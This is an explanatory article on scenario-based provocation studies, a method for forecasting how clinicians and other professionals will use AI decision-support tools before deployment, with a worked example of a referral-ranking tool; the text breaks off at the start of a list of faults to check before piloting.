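# Scenario-based provocation studies: forecasting how people will work with an AI system before it is deployed

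## What is a scenario-based provocation study?

A scenario-based provocation study is a method for learning how people expect to work with a computer system they have never used. Researchers show the system in a hypothetical situation, then ask participants what they would do, which parts of the output they would trust and what they would check first. The method is most useful before an organisation deploys a system, when researchers cannot yet observe real use and changes are still easy to make.

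Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, ran a study of this sort with ten physicians. (XAI is explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output.) They mocked up a screen for a system that did not exist. It looked like an electronic health record with a built-in AI recommendation tool, and they revised it over two rounds of trials with physicians. Each participant then played an attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for a patient, who had to decide on a prescription with the tool's help. Mansi and Riedl asked participants what would make them confident about using something like this, what would not, what mistakes the computer might make, and what mistakes they and other physicians might make while working with it. The researchers kept legal risk out of the wording so that any physician who brought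 up lawsuits would do so unprompted.

The interviews lasted 58 minutes on average. Physicians expected the tool to miss what a doctor learns at the bedside or from a physical examination, and they noted that health records contain many data-entry mistakes. They also worried that in a rushed hospital they and their colleagues would default to the AI's decision. Nobody in the study prescribed anything, so this last worry is a forecast physicians made about themselves. Mansi and Riedl call their insights "formative", meaning that they inform the next design but don't measure what physicians do.

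### The basic terms

A scenario is a short account of particular people using a system in a particular situation, given as text, pictures, video or role-play. For *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), researchers interviewed ten designers using 18 cards, each of which began "What if you could..." and named one possible use of AI. Such a card can start a conversation, but participants can't use it to predict how someone would behave until it includes details such as a client, a deadline and a draft that went wrong.

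A provocation is a scenario or object meant to unsettle habits and assumptions, so that people state what they usually take for granted. For example, the physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study regarded clinical judgment as the best protection for patients, and the fourth question made them consider when that judgment might fail.

The imaginary prescribing tool is an example of decision support, which gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. How well such a tool works also depends on the people, roles, rules and routines around it, and researchers use the word "sociotechnical" for a view that considers all of these together with the tool. In an old Danish case, a new accounting system correctly followed the rules of a public office but did not fit the way its staff worked. The rules allowed a certain kind of loan only twice a year, and developers built that limit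 into the system. Staff had long given out these loans whenever customers needed them. They continued to do so, keeping the accounts by hand and copying everything into the system every six months.

It helps to distinguish trust, reliance and scrutiny because an interviewer can study some of them more easily than others. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of trust questionnaires, participants watched videos that included an automated car driving safely through a city and one that seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They could form an expectation about the car but had no way to rely on it.

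The definition of trust includes possible harm because people's willingness to rely on an app can depend on the stakes. The interviewers in *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) talked to users of a bird-identification app, then asked them to imagine using it in situations with higher stakes, such as a game show where contestants win or lose money on their identifications. Someone may be happy with the app on a walk but want another source on the game show.

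Scrutiny is checking an output before acting on it. It can build trust, as it did for the sixteen clinicians who tried a working risk-prediction tool for *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026). Junior clinicians used the tool to structure their analysis, while experts tried to find flaws in its logic. Too little scrutiny can lead to over-reliance, which is following wrong advice. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting right advice.

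### Stories as early designs

The scenario half of the method comes from software design. Military planners and business strategists had written scenarios since the 1950s, usually about how a whole market or country might change. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, instead wrote scenarios about a person with a task. John Carroll edited the first book on the approach, *Scenario-based design* (1995), and he and Mary Beth Rosson developed the idea into a method for software teams.

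A story about someone using a system can serve as the earliest version of its design, and the easiest to make. In an invented story about the prescribing tool, a resident on a night shift opens the record of a patient with failing kidneys. The tool proposes a dose well below the usual one, and the hospital pharmacist has gone home. Before any code exists, a team can argue about whether the screen should show which blood test lowered the dose, and whom the resident can call. Changing one sentence to put the pharmacist back on duty changes the answers.

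Carroll (1999), in *Five reasons for scenario-based design*, explains why this helps. Stories make developers reflect on their work as they do it. They are concrete but easy to revise. A team can tell the same episode from several points of view and in more or less detail, which reveals the side effects of a decision. Developers can also sort stories into types and reuse what they learned from them. Finally, people who do not write software can discuss a story about their own work. Four of these reasons concern how developers think, one concerns communication with everyone else, and none is that scenarios predict what users will do.

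*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) supports the communication argument. It studied how educators would like AI to support students who are exploring careers. The team began with broad questions and a whiteboard, but the four educators they asked had trouble discussing what support they wanted. After several revisions, the team had a video of about five minutes that connected what an educator enters to what a student sees. They tested again with three educators and were satisfied that people could now state their expectations. Both groups were very small, but it is easy to believe that educators would have trouble answering the broad questions.

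### Provotypes

The provocation half began with Mogensen (1992), who asked in *Towards a Provotyping Approach in Systems Development* how developers can devise something really new and still make sure it fits the work people already do. Part of his answer came from prototyping, in which developers guess at a solution, build some of it, let future users try it and then guess again. Mogensen liked that users learned by handling something, but he complained that teams end up polishing the details of the current prototype and stop questioning the premises behind it. The other part of his answer came from activity theory, a theory of collective human activity that treats the contradictions in a practice as the force that changes it.

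A person hammering a nail hardly notices the hammer. Mogensen argued that people stop noticing the rules, shared vocabulary and division of labour in their work in much the same way, and that they could not work otherwise. This makes all three hard to study. He wrote that observation alone shows what people do and perhaps how they do it, but not why, and that asking individuals is not enough either. He proposed "provocation through concrete experience", in which people do familiar work in an unfamiliar way, so that the habit fails and the reasons for it come out.

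Mogensen's best example is from the Danish labour inspection service. A researcher was demonstrating a prototype for recording inspectors' weekly travel when a participant interrupted: "we don't do it that way." The group first discussed how to fix the prototype. Then someone asked why they didn't do it that way. Two inspectors began to argue, revealing that the new records would let others check where an inspector had been, which the existing ones did not. The seemingly procedural issue was about money and control, which nothing in the earlier investigation had suggested. Mogensen attributed this discovery to the concreteness of the prototype, the "why" question, and the presence of more than one inspector. He called an object used for this purpose a provotype.

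Mogensen's approach complicates the use of this method for forecasting in two ways. First, he intended provotypes to expose problems in current practice, and what people thought of the provotype itself was secondary. Second, he insisted that people act rather than just talk. He criticized two related techniques, one based on group critique and fantasy and the other on metaphors, as purely intellectual and detached from the work. The same objection could be made against a study that shows physicians a picture and asks what they would do. Role-play comes closer to what he wanted, provided that participants keep their real job roles, and he suggested using long, coherent scenarios instead of isolated problems.

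Two decades later, Boer, Donovan and Buur (2013) revived the idea for product development in *Challenging Industry Conceptions with Provotypes*. They worked with five building-industry companies whose engineers thought of indoor comfort as a set of measurements, while fieldwork with families had shown that people judge a room as a whole. The designers built a lamp that turned five measurements, including temperature and carbon dioxide, into one shifting pattern of light, and brought it to a workshop. The lamp started a good argument, but afterwards the company partners still believed that people could use measurements to decide what to do.

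So the designers built a second object, the "Sensitive Aunt", and left one in each company for a month. It displayed no numbers, but glowed and pulsed according to the temperature and air quality. When someone pressed two buttons, it gave advice in a randomly chosen tone, from commanding to merely suggestive. Most employees saw no use for it at first, then gradually got used to it. Three engineers who shared an office could not accept how inaccurate the advice was. The user-guide department laughed at it. One woman asked a colleague to open a window because the Aunt had recommended it. By the end, the partners talked less about teaching people what to do and more about supporting them.

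This evidence is weak, because the partners recounted their colleagues' reactions at a meeting and the designers who had built the object chose which remarks to print. Still, reactions changed over the month, and an hour-long interview would have captured only the first ones.

### How common such studies are

The closest thing to a full count of these studies is a literature review, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). It covers papers from January 2015 to January 2025 in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. After 555 records were screened, the review kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Use of the method has grown quickly, from about two papers a year between 2015 and 2020 to 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Twenty-one of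 the 59 papers (36%) are mainly about AI. All but one of those appeared in 2022 or later, and they make up roughly half of the papers from that period.

The reviewers sorted the papers by main purpose:

| Main purpose | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gather stakeholders' needs and values | 22 (37%) | What older adults expect of a voice assistant that gives health information |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 (20%) | Young Black adults designing future technologies with researchers |
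| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 (17%) | The television series *Black Mirror* as teaching material for computing students |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 (17%) | A role-playing game in which software developers look for security threats |
| Explore perceptions and impact of a novel technology | 5 (8%) | A contraceptive implant with a microchip |

The last row is the closest to a scenario-based provocation study, and it has only five papers. They cover the implant, intimate devices, a stick for sharing smells, a system to counter harassment on social networks, and technologies that change how people perceive their bodies. None is about a tool that advises a professional.

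Five is probably too low a count of the relevant work. The table lists each paper under only one main purpose, so some of the 12 AI papers among the 22 on needs and values may also be relevant. Barnett and colleagues searched only the ACM library, and they excluded seven papers that questioned potential users to improve a particular design. Their search also required a phrase such as "scenario-based" or "speculative design" in the title or abstract. Mansi and Riedl's study came out too late for the review, but the search would have missed it anyway because neither its title nor its abstract contains the word "scenario".

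The review also covers how much participants shaped the scenarios and designs. In 21 of the 59 papers, they only gave feedback, rankings or similar responses, and in 19 of those 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. Participants could alter what the researchers had proposed in another 13 papers, helped create the scenarios or designs in 17, and had real authority over the outcome in five. The remaining three papers involved no participants. In a study like Mansi and Riedl's, participants only give feedback, so its usefulness depends on the researchers having imagined the right situation.

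Futures researchers distinguish between asking what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen goal. Most of the 59 papers describe several plausible futures, so they address what can happen. A hospital that wants to know how its staff will treat a new tool is asking what will happen, and it needs some further reason to think the same method can predict this.

### Neighbouring methods

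A usability test needs a system that people can operate. The sixteen clinicians did real tasks on the risk-prediction tool while researchers recorded completion times and error rates and collected ratings of workload and usability. A provotype can look like such a system. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people a clickable imitation of TikTok with sliders for how much their location, searches or friends should influence the feed. But the team built it to start a discussion about control, not as a step towards a finished product, and the study's main results are what people said in the interviews.

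Vignette experiments also use written scenarios, but vary their features systematically to estimate how each one affects people's answers. For *In AI We Trust?* (2019), researchers combined seven features, each with two possible values, into 128 descriptions of a decision process and had 362 online workers rate them. In software engineering, "scenario-based" often refers to testing a machine under a fixed set of conditions, such as the traffic situations a self-driving car might meet, which doesn't require human participants to imagine anything. Barnett and colleagues had to exclude many papers of this kind.

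"Provocation" also has a second meaning. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, use it for short critiques that an AI tool shows beside its own suggestions. Their tool suggests criteria for shortlisting, for example, job applicants, and adds a warning of at most two sentences about each criterion's risks or biases. In a study with 24 participants, they found that such warnings can prompt critical thinking. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes two tools that go further by withholding additional help until users contribute their own thoughts. These provocations are part of the product and appear while people work, whereas the provocation in a scenario study is used by the researcher only during the interview. A team could write a scenario about a tool that criticises its own suggestions and ask people whether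 they would read the criticism. To find out whether people still read it after dozens of cases in a week, the team would need an observational field study, in which researchers watch or record people using a system in their ordinary work.

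## What can people tell us about a system they have never used?

A physician looking at a mock-up of a prescribing tool might say, "I would check the kidney results before accepting that dose." As evidence of what the physician thinks today, the remark needs little defence. But a hospital wants to know whether its physicians will check once the tool is on the ward. To get from the remark to that conclusion, the hospital has to assume four things:

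1. The situation the physician imagines is the one that will occur.
2. The physician knows how they would act in it.
3. When it occurs, they will act as they intended.
4. The hospital will let them, by leaving them the time and authority to check.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If, for illustration, each of the four has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even if an assumption fails, physicians might still check, for example because the software blocks the prescription until they open the results. The prediction would then come true for a reason unrelated to the interview.

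### Testing the four assumptions

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied free flight, an air traffic control system that had been proposed but did not exist. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods gathered a pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average, around a drawing of a future radar screen. The researchers had prepared the group with faked pages from future handbooks. They then presented a scenario in which two streams of traffic were crossing and one aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb.

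The group could not agree on what situation they were in. One controller expected the aircraft to head for the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to fly to its approach point and wait there until its arrival time. The flight plan pointed to the airline's home base, but the pilot doubted that most crews would go there. Procedures for radio failure existed, but Dekker and Woods noted that these indicate what a crew might do, not necessarily what it will do. If interviewed alone, each controller would probably have pictured one of these flights and answered questions about that one.

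The controllers could not tell from experience how they would act, either. One wanted to take all the incoming aircraft under direct control at once, but the others protested that nobody could suddenly take charge of so many. The group considered having every aircraft announce its moves in advance, then controlling only the first few arrivals, then just issuing a warning, but found a serious fault in each idea. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" If Dekker and Woods had stopped after the first suggestion, they would have recorded a firm intention to intervene and missed the objections from colleagues that showed it was unreliable.

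Dekker and Woods mention a 1976 report on the steelmaker Hoogovens, where supervisors were responsible for a newly automated process but could see little of what it was doing. They did not know whether stepping in would interfere with the system's own attempts to correct a fault, so they frequently let faults get worse. If asked beforehand whether they would act on a growing fault, they would presumably have said yes, but that is a guess. Only studies that record both what people intend to do and what they actually do can measure the gap.

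Finally, an organisation can take away people's opportunity to act as they intended. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, quotes a review of military equipment in the Gulf War. Designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but military leaders used each advance to ask people to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods generalises this into a "law of stretched systems", by which people exploit any improvement until the system is running at full capacity again. If the prescribing tool saves two minutes per patient and the hospital responds by booking more patients, a physician who sincerely meant to check the kidney results no longer has time. "Law" seems too strong, because a hospital can choose to protect the time for checking, but a physician in an interview cannot make that choice on the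 hospital's behalf.

### Which conclusions need which assumptions

Researchers can draw many useful conclusions from an interview without all four assumptions. The examples below are invented statements about the prescribing tool.

| Kind of conclusion | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | "Our records contain many typing errors" | The physician describes today's work accurately |
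| Needs and norms | "The screen should show which test lowered the dose" | The imagined situation resembles the real one closely enough for the demand to apply |
| Reasons for trust | "I'd trust it more if a pharmacist had reviewed it" | The same, and the physician knows what influences their trust |
| Intentions | "I plan to check every lowered dose" | The physician imagines the right situation and knows how they would respond |
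| Individual behaviour | "This physician will check" | All four assumptions |
| Effects on a whole organisation | "Dosing errors will fall across the hospital" | All four assumptions for many people at once, and a correct account of how their actions combine |

People can be wrong even about the first row. In a review of his field in *Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll (1997) pointed out that field studies often uncover circumstances that users are unaware of. He added that field studies cannot reveal the perspectives and insights that users bring to development when they act as designers. So for needs and norms, talking to people has an advantage over watching them.

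Dekker and Woods drew a conclusion about the controller's job rather than the people doing it. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify disrupting traffic, but waiting for evidence leaves little time to solve the problem. Sessions with other problems, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, led to the same dilemma. This finding would hold even if every controller later acted differently from what they said in the laboratory. Dekker and Woods also considered the objection that controllers would improve with practice, and replied that practice might help a little but could not remove a conflict built into the role. Their sessions are good evidence that the conflict exists, but the claim that training could never remove it is weaker because they did not train anyone.

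### The envisioned-world problem

Researchers can only study work as people do it today, but new technology will change that work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong. Woods and Dekker called this the envisioned-world problem. Miller and Feigh's *Addressing the envisioned world problem* applied the idea to human spaceflight and listed the four properties Woods and Dekker gave it: plurality, underspecification, lack of grounding and overconfidence. Free flight had all four, and each can distort an interview.

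Plurality means that there are several proposed versions of the future. In the 1990s, for example, American planners promoted free flight while European planners had their own proposals for flexible routes. An interviewer has to pick one version to ask about, and the answers may not apply to the others.

Each version is also underspecified, leaving out much of what working in that future would involve. Under free flight, controllers were supposed to step in when traffic became too dense or when other conditions compromised safety. Density was still a hypothetical measure, and the "other conditions" could have been almost anything. Participants fill such gaps themselves, often without saying so. Two physicians may seem to disagree about a prescribing tool because one imagines it using the latest blood test and the other imagines it using last month's.

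A vision lacks grounding when it ignores or contradicts existing research. Planners expected controllers to have less work once they only supervised, although earlier studies of automation had found that supervising often changes the demands on people without reducing them. If a researcher repeats the planners' expectation in a scenario, participants will answer believing they'll have time to spare.

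Overconfidence is the belief that the new system will have the predicted consequences and no others. Miller and Feigh cite an automated air traffic control project that took 14 years, cost $5 billion and never went into service. They blame a narrow focus on technology and a failure to define the future work adequately. In an interview, an overconfident researcher may describe a tool that never fails and then ask whether people would trust it.

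Dekker and Woods decided against waiting for a more complete design, because a design becomes harder to change as development goes on. They argued that a study of a future system gets its validity from problems that represent the system's real weak points and from participants who bring real expertise to them, rather than from a realistic-looking simulator. They therefore chose incidents that could happen in any era of air traffic control. A radio can fail under every version of free flight, so this choice deals well with plurality, but it does less about underspecification. Dekker and Woods used still images of the radar and set no hard time limit because they wanted the group to consider as many possibilities as they could. As a result, the session gives little idea of what a controller would do with only forty seconds to act.

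Miller and Feigh suggest starting with constraints that will hold for any design. For example, a message from Mars takes between 4 and 20 minutes to reach Earth, depending on the planets' positions, so a crew on Mars cannot get an immediate answer from mission control. They would then ask how today's tools would cope with the delay before proposing new ones. For the prescribing tool, a similar starting point might be that the hospital has no pharmacist on duty at night. A participant can reason about this without guessing how the software works.

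### How a tool changes the task

Even a complete description of a tool leaves out what happens after people start to use it. Carroll and Rosson wrote in 1992 about the task-artifact cycle, in which a tool (the artifact) changes the task it was designed for. People's current task sets the requirements for the tool. The tool's features then make some ways of working easier and rule out others. *Integrating Development of Task and Object Models* also describes this dependence. As people adapt, their task changes and creates requirements that the original design did not address.

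Carroll's review describes a way to anticipate some of this. He and Rosson treated every design as a set of claims about what its users need, know and do, and looked for drawbacks as well as benefits. For instance, animated demonstrations in a programming tool may motivate learners and suggest suitable goals, but they may also make learners passive or suggest goals that are too difficult. A team can identify such trade-offs before anyone has used the tool, but it can't tell which effect will be stronger.

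Dekker and Woods expected an alarm for possible conflicts to change the task of air traffic controllers. Designers would add the alarm to help controllers decide when to step in, but someone has to set the threshold at which it sounds. If the threshold is too low, the alarm goes off before there is a meaningful problem, and if it is too high, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Either way, the machine now makes part of the judgement it was meant to support. Dekker and Woods preferred a system that keeps reporting how hard it is working to keep things stable, so that a controller can ask questions before taking over.

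First-time participants tend to picture their present task with a new tool added to it. Woods finds the same habit among people who promote new technology and calls it the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a physician today opens the kidney results to calculate a dose and may notice while reading them that something is wrong. Once a tool calculates the dose, the physician no longer has to open that page, so checking the results becomes an extra step. A physician who says "I always look at the kidney results" may be accurately describing a habit that the tool will remove.

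An interviewer can partly make up for this with a what-if branch, which changes one feature of a scenario to see whether the answer changes. In one branch, the tool has been on the ward for three years and the newest residents have never calculated a dose by hand. Participants may then notice a problem they missed before. But their answers now depend on more imagined history, which makes the first of the four assumptions harder to meet.

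### Trust before first use

Trust also changes with use. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 framework divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience, and includes the initial learned trust a person has before using a particular system and the dynamic learned trust that develops during use.

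According to *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017), personal factors such as age and culture affect the first layer, dispositional trust, while the type of task and its context affect the second, situational trust. Pak also notes that this framework and others like it only hint at the role of the domain in which people use a technology. Researchers should therefore be careful about applying what people say about trusting a car to a tool for prescribing drugs.

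A first-time participant brings dispositional trust to the interview. Their situational trust applies only to the situation they imagine, so it is only as informative as the scenario. They also have initial learned trust from other software, what colleagues say and the researcher's description of the system. They cannot have dynamic learned trust, which develops through use. Hoff and Bashir built their framework from 127 studies, including only experiments in which people had used an automated system to achieve a goal. The framework can therefore help researchers interpret scenario interviews, but it is not based on evidence from them.

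How a researcher introduces a system can affect people's trust in it even after they start using it. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) found that people adjusted their trust in an automated vehicle to the information they received before and during their first drive. Malfunctions and requests to take over the controls lowered trust temporarily, and it recovered as the drive continued without errors. People who had been openly informed about the system beforehand did not show this drop. A scenario that mentions the prescribing tool's limits may therefore produce a different level of trust than one that omits them, so interviewers should record exactly what they told people.

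Once people start using a system, their trust in it depends on how it performs. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people each completed 40 trials of a memory task. They chose which of two images they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then made a final choice. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If something similar happens on a hospital ward, physicians' trust in a tool after a month will depend partly on how often it has failed them, which no participant can know in advance. An interviewer can ask people to imagine that the tool has been wrong twice in fifty cases. Their answers show how they expect those errors to affect their trust, which may differ from the actual effect.

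### Are the answers forecasts?

Many scenario scholars would agree with Barnett and colleagues that scenarios do not predict the future. Barnett and colleagues quote Varum and Melo's view that scenarios help people "recognize, consider and reflect on the uncertainties they are likely to face". On this view, a scenario can be valuable even if its events never happen. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Let's Talk Futures* that speculative designers deliberately include improbable futures when these might teach something. In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) are interested in such activities as a way to encourage ethical reflection, and accuracy hardly matters for that purpose.

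The field isn't unanimous, however. Börjeson and colleagues treat accounts of what will happen as one type of scenario, which they call predictive. Futures researchers make probabilistic forecasts with methods such as trend analysis, and they use workshops and expert panels to explore what is plausible. A scenario interview looks much more like a workshop or an expert panel than like trend analysis.

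Designers have to commit to a prediction about how people will use a system. Dorrestijn, van der Voort and Verbeek (2014) begin a paper on product design by asking how to forecast the future use of technologies. A team that removes a warning because eight out of ten physicians said they would check anyway has made a prediction, whatever it calls its method. Woods similarly argues that when people promote a new technology, their claims about how it will change work are hypotheses, which observers at the point of change often find quite wrong. Avoiding the word "forecast" doesn't protect a team from being wrong, and it may make errors harder to catch, because a team that believes it is only exploring has less reason to check whether it was right. Sanchez and colleagues found that researchers in human-computer interaction seldom examine how plausible their scenarios are, even when the scenarios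 are set far in the future.

An answer becomes a forecast when someone turns it into a statement that could prove false. The statement has to specify who will do what, in which situation, with which version of the system and over what period. It also needs a probability, and the team has to write it down before deployment and decide how to check it. "Physicians will want to check the tool" meets almost none of these requirements. A better version is: "In the first three months, night-shift physicians will open the kidney results in at least 60% of cases in which version 1 has lowered the dose. We think this is 70% likely." With enough such statements, a team can score its forecasts against what people did.

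The physicians said in the interview what they would do, and the researcher then made this forecast by estimating how likely each of the four assumptions was to hold. If eight out of ten physicians say they would check, a researcher who knows the ward is short-staffed can reasonably forecast that they will check in fewer than half of cases. The researcher bases that forecast on the interviews, staffing records and experience with earlier tools.

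Some forecasts will never be tested because the study changes the design. *The Future as a Design Problem* (Reeves, Goulden and Dingwall, 2016) points out that every action in the present helps shape a future that it cannot determine. If physicians say that they would probably stop checking, and the hospital responds by putting the kidney results next to the dose, nobody will learn whether they would have stopped. The team can still test a new forecast about the revised screen if it writes one before the tool reaches the ward.

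## How is a scenario written so that the answers are informative?

A participant can answer almost any question about an imaginary system, so it is easy to run an interview that yields confident answers and little information. An answer is informative if it could have turned out differently, and if the difference would change what the team builds or expects. Writing a scenario that yields such answers takes seven steps:

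1. Study the work as people do it now.
2. Choose points about future use that are uncertain and that matter for a decision.
3. Write a base scenario.
4. Add what-if branches that change one feature each.
5. Write neutral probes, the questions the interviewer will ask.
6. Pilot the material and repair it.
7. Record forecasts before deployment.

The worked example is a tool that ranks referral letters, in which general practitioners (GPs) ask a hospital specialist to see a patient. The tool, the clinic, the interviews and all their numbers are invented.

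### Present work and open questions

Scenarios take their background from real clinics. *An approach to make general practitioner referrals suitable for artificial intelligence deployment* (Lesiawan, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) describes a cardiology service at Waitematā in New Zealand, where GPs send electronic referral letters, mostly in free text. A clerk registers each letter, and a cardiologist either declines it or accepts it and sets a priority. Nine doctors and one nurse sort the letters and can't keep up, because the number of letters grows by 1,374 every year. The cardiologists also differ in how many letters they decline. Only 29% of surveyed GPs were confident that they knew what information a cardiology referral needs.

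In the scenario, letters will often leave things out, and time pressure is an ordinary part of the job. Cardiologists disagree with each other, so a scenario that says "the tool was wrong" also needs to say who decided what was right. The example is realistic. In *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening* (2025), Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues built a machine-learning tool that screens referral letters for rheumatology.

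The team should not spend interview time on questions it can answer better another way. It can measure the tool's accuracy on last year's letters. It can also count disagreements by running the tool alongside the clinicians without showing them its output, which Lesiawan and colleagues propose as the first stage for a simpler tool of their own. Neither test shows what clinicians will do when they see a ranking they think is wrong. The invented team makes this its main question because the answer affects the design. If clinicians seldom open the original letter, the hospital will display the letter in full beside the ranking.

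### The base scenario

A base scenario needs an actor with a goal, a setting, an account of what the tool does, and something at stake.

In this invented base scenario, Dr Osei is a cardiologist at a heart clinic that receives about 100 referral letters a week. On Tuesday afternoon, ten letters remain, and Dr Osei has 30 minutes to decide how soon the clinic should see each patient. A new tool has ranked the week's letters from most to least urgent. Ranks 1 to 10 count as "urgent", 11 to 50 as "soon" and the rest as "routine". Urgent patients wait two weeks, and routine patients wait four months. For each letter, Dr Osei reads a two-line summary and picks a provisional priority. The screen then shows the tool's rank, a one-sentence reason and a button that opens the original letter. Dr Osei makes the final decision. When the hospital tried the tool on last year's letters, the tool ranked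 1 in 20 urgent letters as routine. The next summary describes a 58-year-old who gets tired on the stairs. Dr Osei picks "soon". The tool ranks the letter 31st and gives the reason "tired on exertion, no chest pain recorded". Dr Osei has not yet confirmed the priority.

Without the provisional priority, nobody could count disagreements later, because a clinician who briefly doubts a ranking and then accepts it would leave no record of the doubt.

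The story in a scenario stops just before the decision. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) gave participants a story about parents ordering a robot nanny. It broke off while the parents were choosing the robot's attributes, and participants wrote the rest. To nudge participants to think about other people's values, Liao and Muller also mentioned that the parents had started from their friends' settings. That suits a study of values, but a team that wants forecasts should avoid such nudges, because it could not tell whether participants would have thought of their friends anyway.

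The scenario also leaves out why Dr Osei might accept or reject the ranking. *The Use of Vignettes to Improve the Validity of Qualitative Interviews* recommends describing the context and the parts of a programme, but not the mechanisms behind its effects. If the scenario said that Dr Osei relied on the tool because she was tired, participants could simply repeat that explanation. Plain text is enough for this example, though other media can add realism. Someone who sorts referral letters for a living should check the scenario, whether a researcher or a language model drafts it.

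### Branches that change one feature

In *Qualitative Vignette Experiments*, Harrits and Møller propose varying a scenario's information in a controlled way during a semi-structured interview, so that the interviewer can learn both whether an answer changed and why. In the base scenario, the tool agrees with Dr Osei, who therefore has nothing to overrule. The first branch introduces a disagreement, and each of the other branches makes one further change to the first.

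| Invented branch | Changed text | What the team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The tool disagrees | "The tool ranks the letter 84th, which counts as routine." | Whether disagreement leads clinicians to open the letter |
| It gives no reasons | "The screen shows the rank but no reason." | Whether clinicians use the reason to decide if they should look further |
| A colleague was wrong | "Last week a colleague overruled the tool on another letter. Later tests showed that the tool had been right." | Whether one bad experience makes people reluctant to overrule |
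| Time is short | "Forty letters remain, and Dr Osei has 30 minutes." | Whether clinicians still check when they have 45 seconds per letter |

Changing one sentence in a scenario may change more than one of the participant's beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that calls a country "a democracy". This also changes people's beliefs about where the country is, so a difference in their answers may not be due to democracy alone. In the referral example, a participant may assume that a tool without reasons is an older or cheaper model. After hearing about the colleague's mistake, they may decide that the tool is more accurate than the hospital's test suggested. The interviewer can reduce this problem by repeating in every branch that the tool ranks 1 in 20 urgent letters as routine, and by asking what else the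 participant now believes about the tool.

Some detail peculiar to one patient may also affect the answers. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* (Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, 2021), a review of vignette experiments, recommends showing the same factor in several ways and accounting for the order in which participants see the vignettes. The invented team could write a second disagreement about a different patient and alternate the order of the last three branches. A dozen participants are too few for precise estimates, but these changes might reveal that everyone was reacting to the tiredness on the stairs.

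### Questions that do not suggest the answer

"Would you check the original letter?" is a poor first question because it tells a clinician that checking is an option and probably the responsible one. Sheringham and colleagues describe a study of Dutch paediatricians whose spontaneous judgements about autism showed ethnic bias. When the researchers prompted them to consider autism, the bias disappeared. If that study had used only the prompted question, it would have missed the bias. A busy clinician at a screen gets no such prompt, so the interviewer should start with open questions:

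- "What do you make of this situation?"
- "What do you think Dr Osei would do next?"
- "What would you do?"
- "What, if anything, would you look at before deciding?"
- "What would have to be different for you to do something else?"
- "What have you assumed about the tool that I didn't tell you?"

Participants find it easier to admit to cutting corners when the interviewer asks about Dr Osei first. Western, Hislop and Hope (2026), in *Exploring sensitive topics in assessment research through vignette-based interviewing*, used fictional students to discuss how people play the system in practical medical exams. In one story, a student gave an examiner the outdated treatment plan that the examiner had taught. A senior educator said she would do the same in the student's place, which she might not have admitted if asked directly about her own exams. However, answers about a character may only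 describe what people consider normal, so the interviewer still needs to ask the third question.

The fifth question lets participants invent their own branches. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This (2026)*, an interview study about generative AI on decentralised social media, used a similar question with each of its seven scenarios. It asked participants to think aloud and then say what changes, if any, might alter their views.

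Participants may also try to please the interviewer. *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The same bias can affect answers about imagined experiences. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), participants in a thought experiment about feeling that a virtual body is one's own gave answers that fitted the hypothesis even when they did not experience the illusion.

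Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* provides good evidence on the other side. They repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants, and telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find did not change the effects. But these were online surveys, and a clinician talking to someone who may have built the tool is in a situation closer to the one in Bangalore. It takes little effort to have someone outside the development team do the interviews and say so at the start.

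### Piloting and repairing the text

A pilot shows whether people understand the story and whether it gives them something to talk about. Western and colleagues ran two pilot interviews, and one participant repeatedly had to stop and reread. In one story, the researchers cut the named characters from four to two and deleted a scene in which a student reports the incident to an examiner. They also kept adjusting their stories during the main interviews. This is risky in a forecasting study because a change in the answers may come from the new wording. A forecasting team should either keep the text fixed after the pilot or record which version each person saw.

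Four faults are worth looking for before the first pilot:

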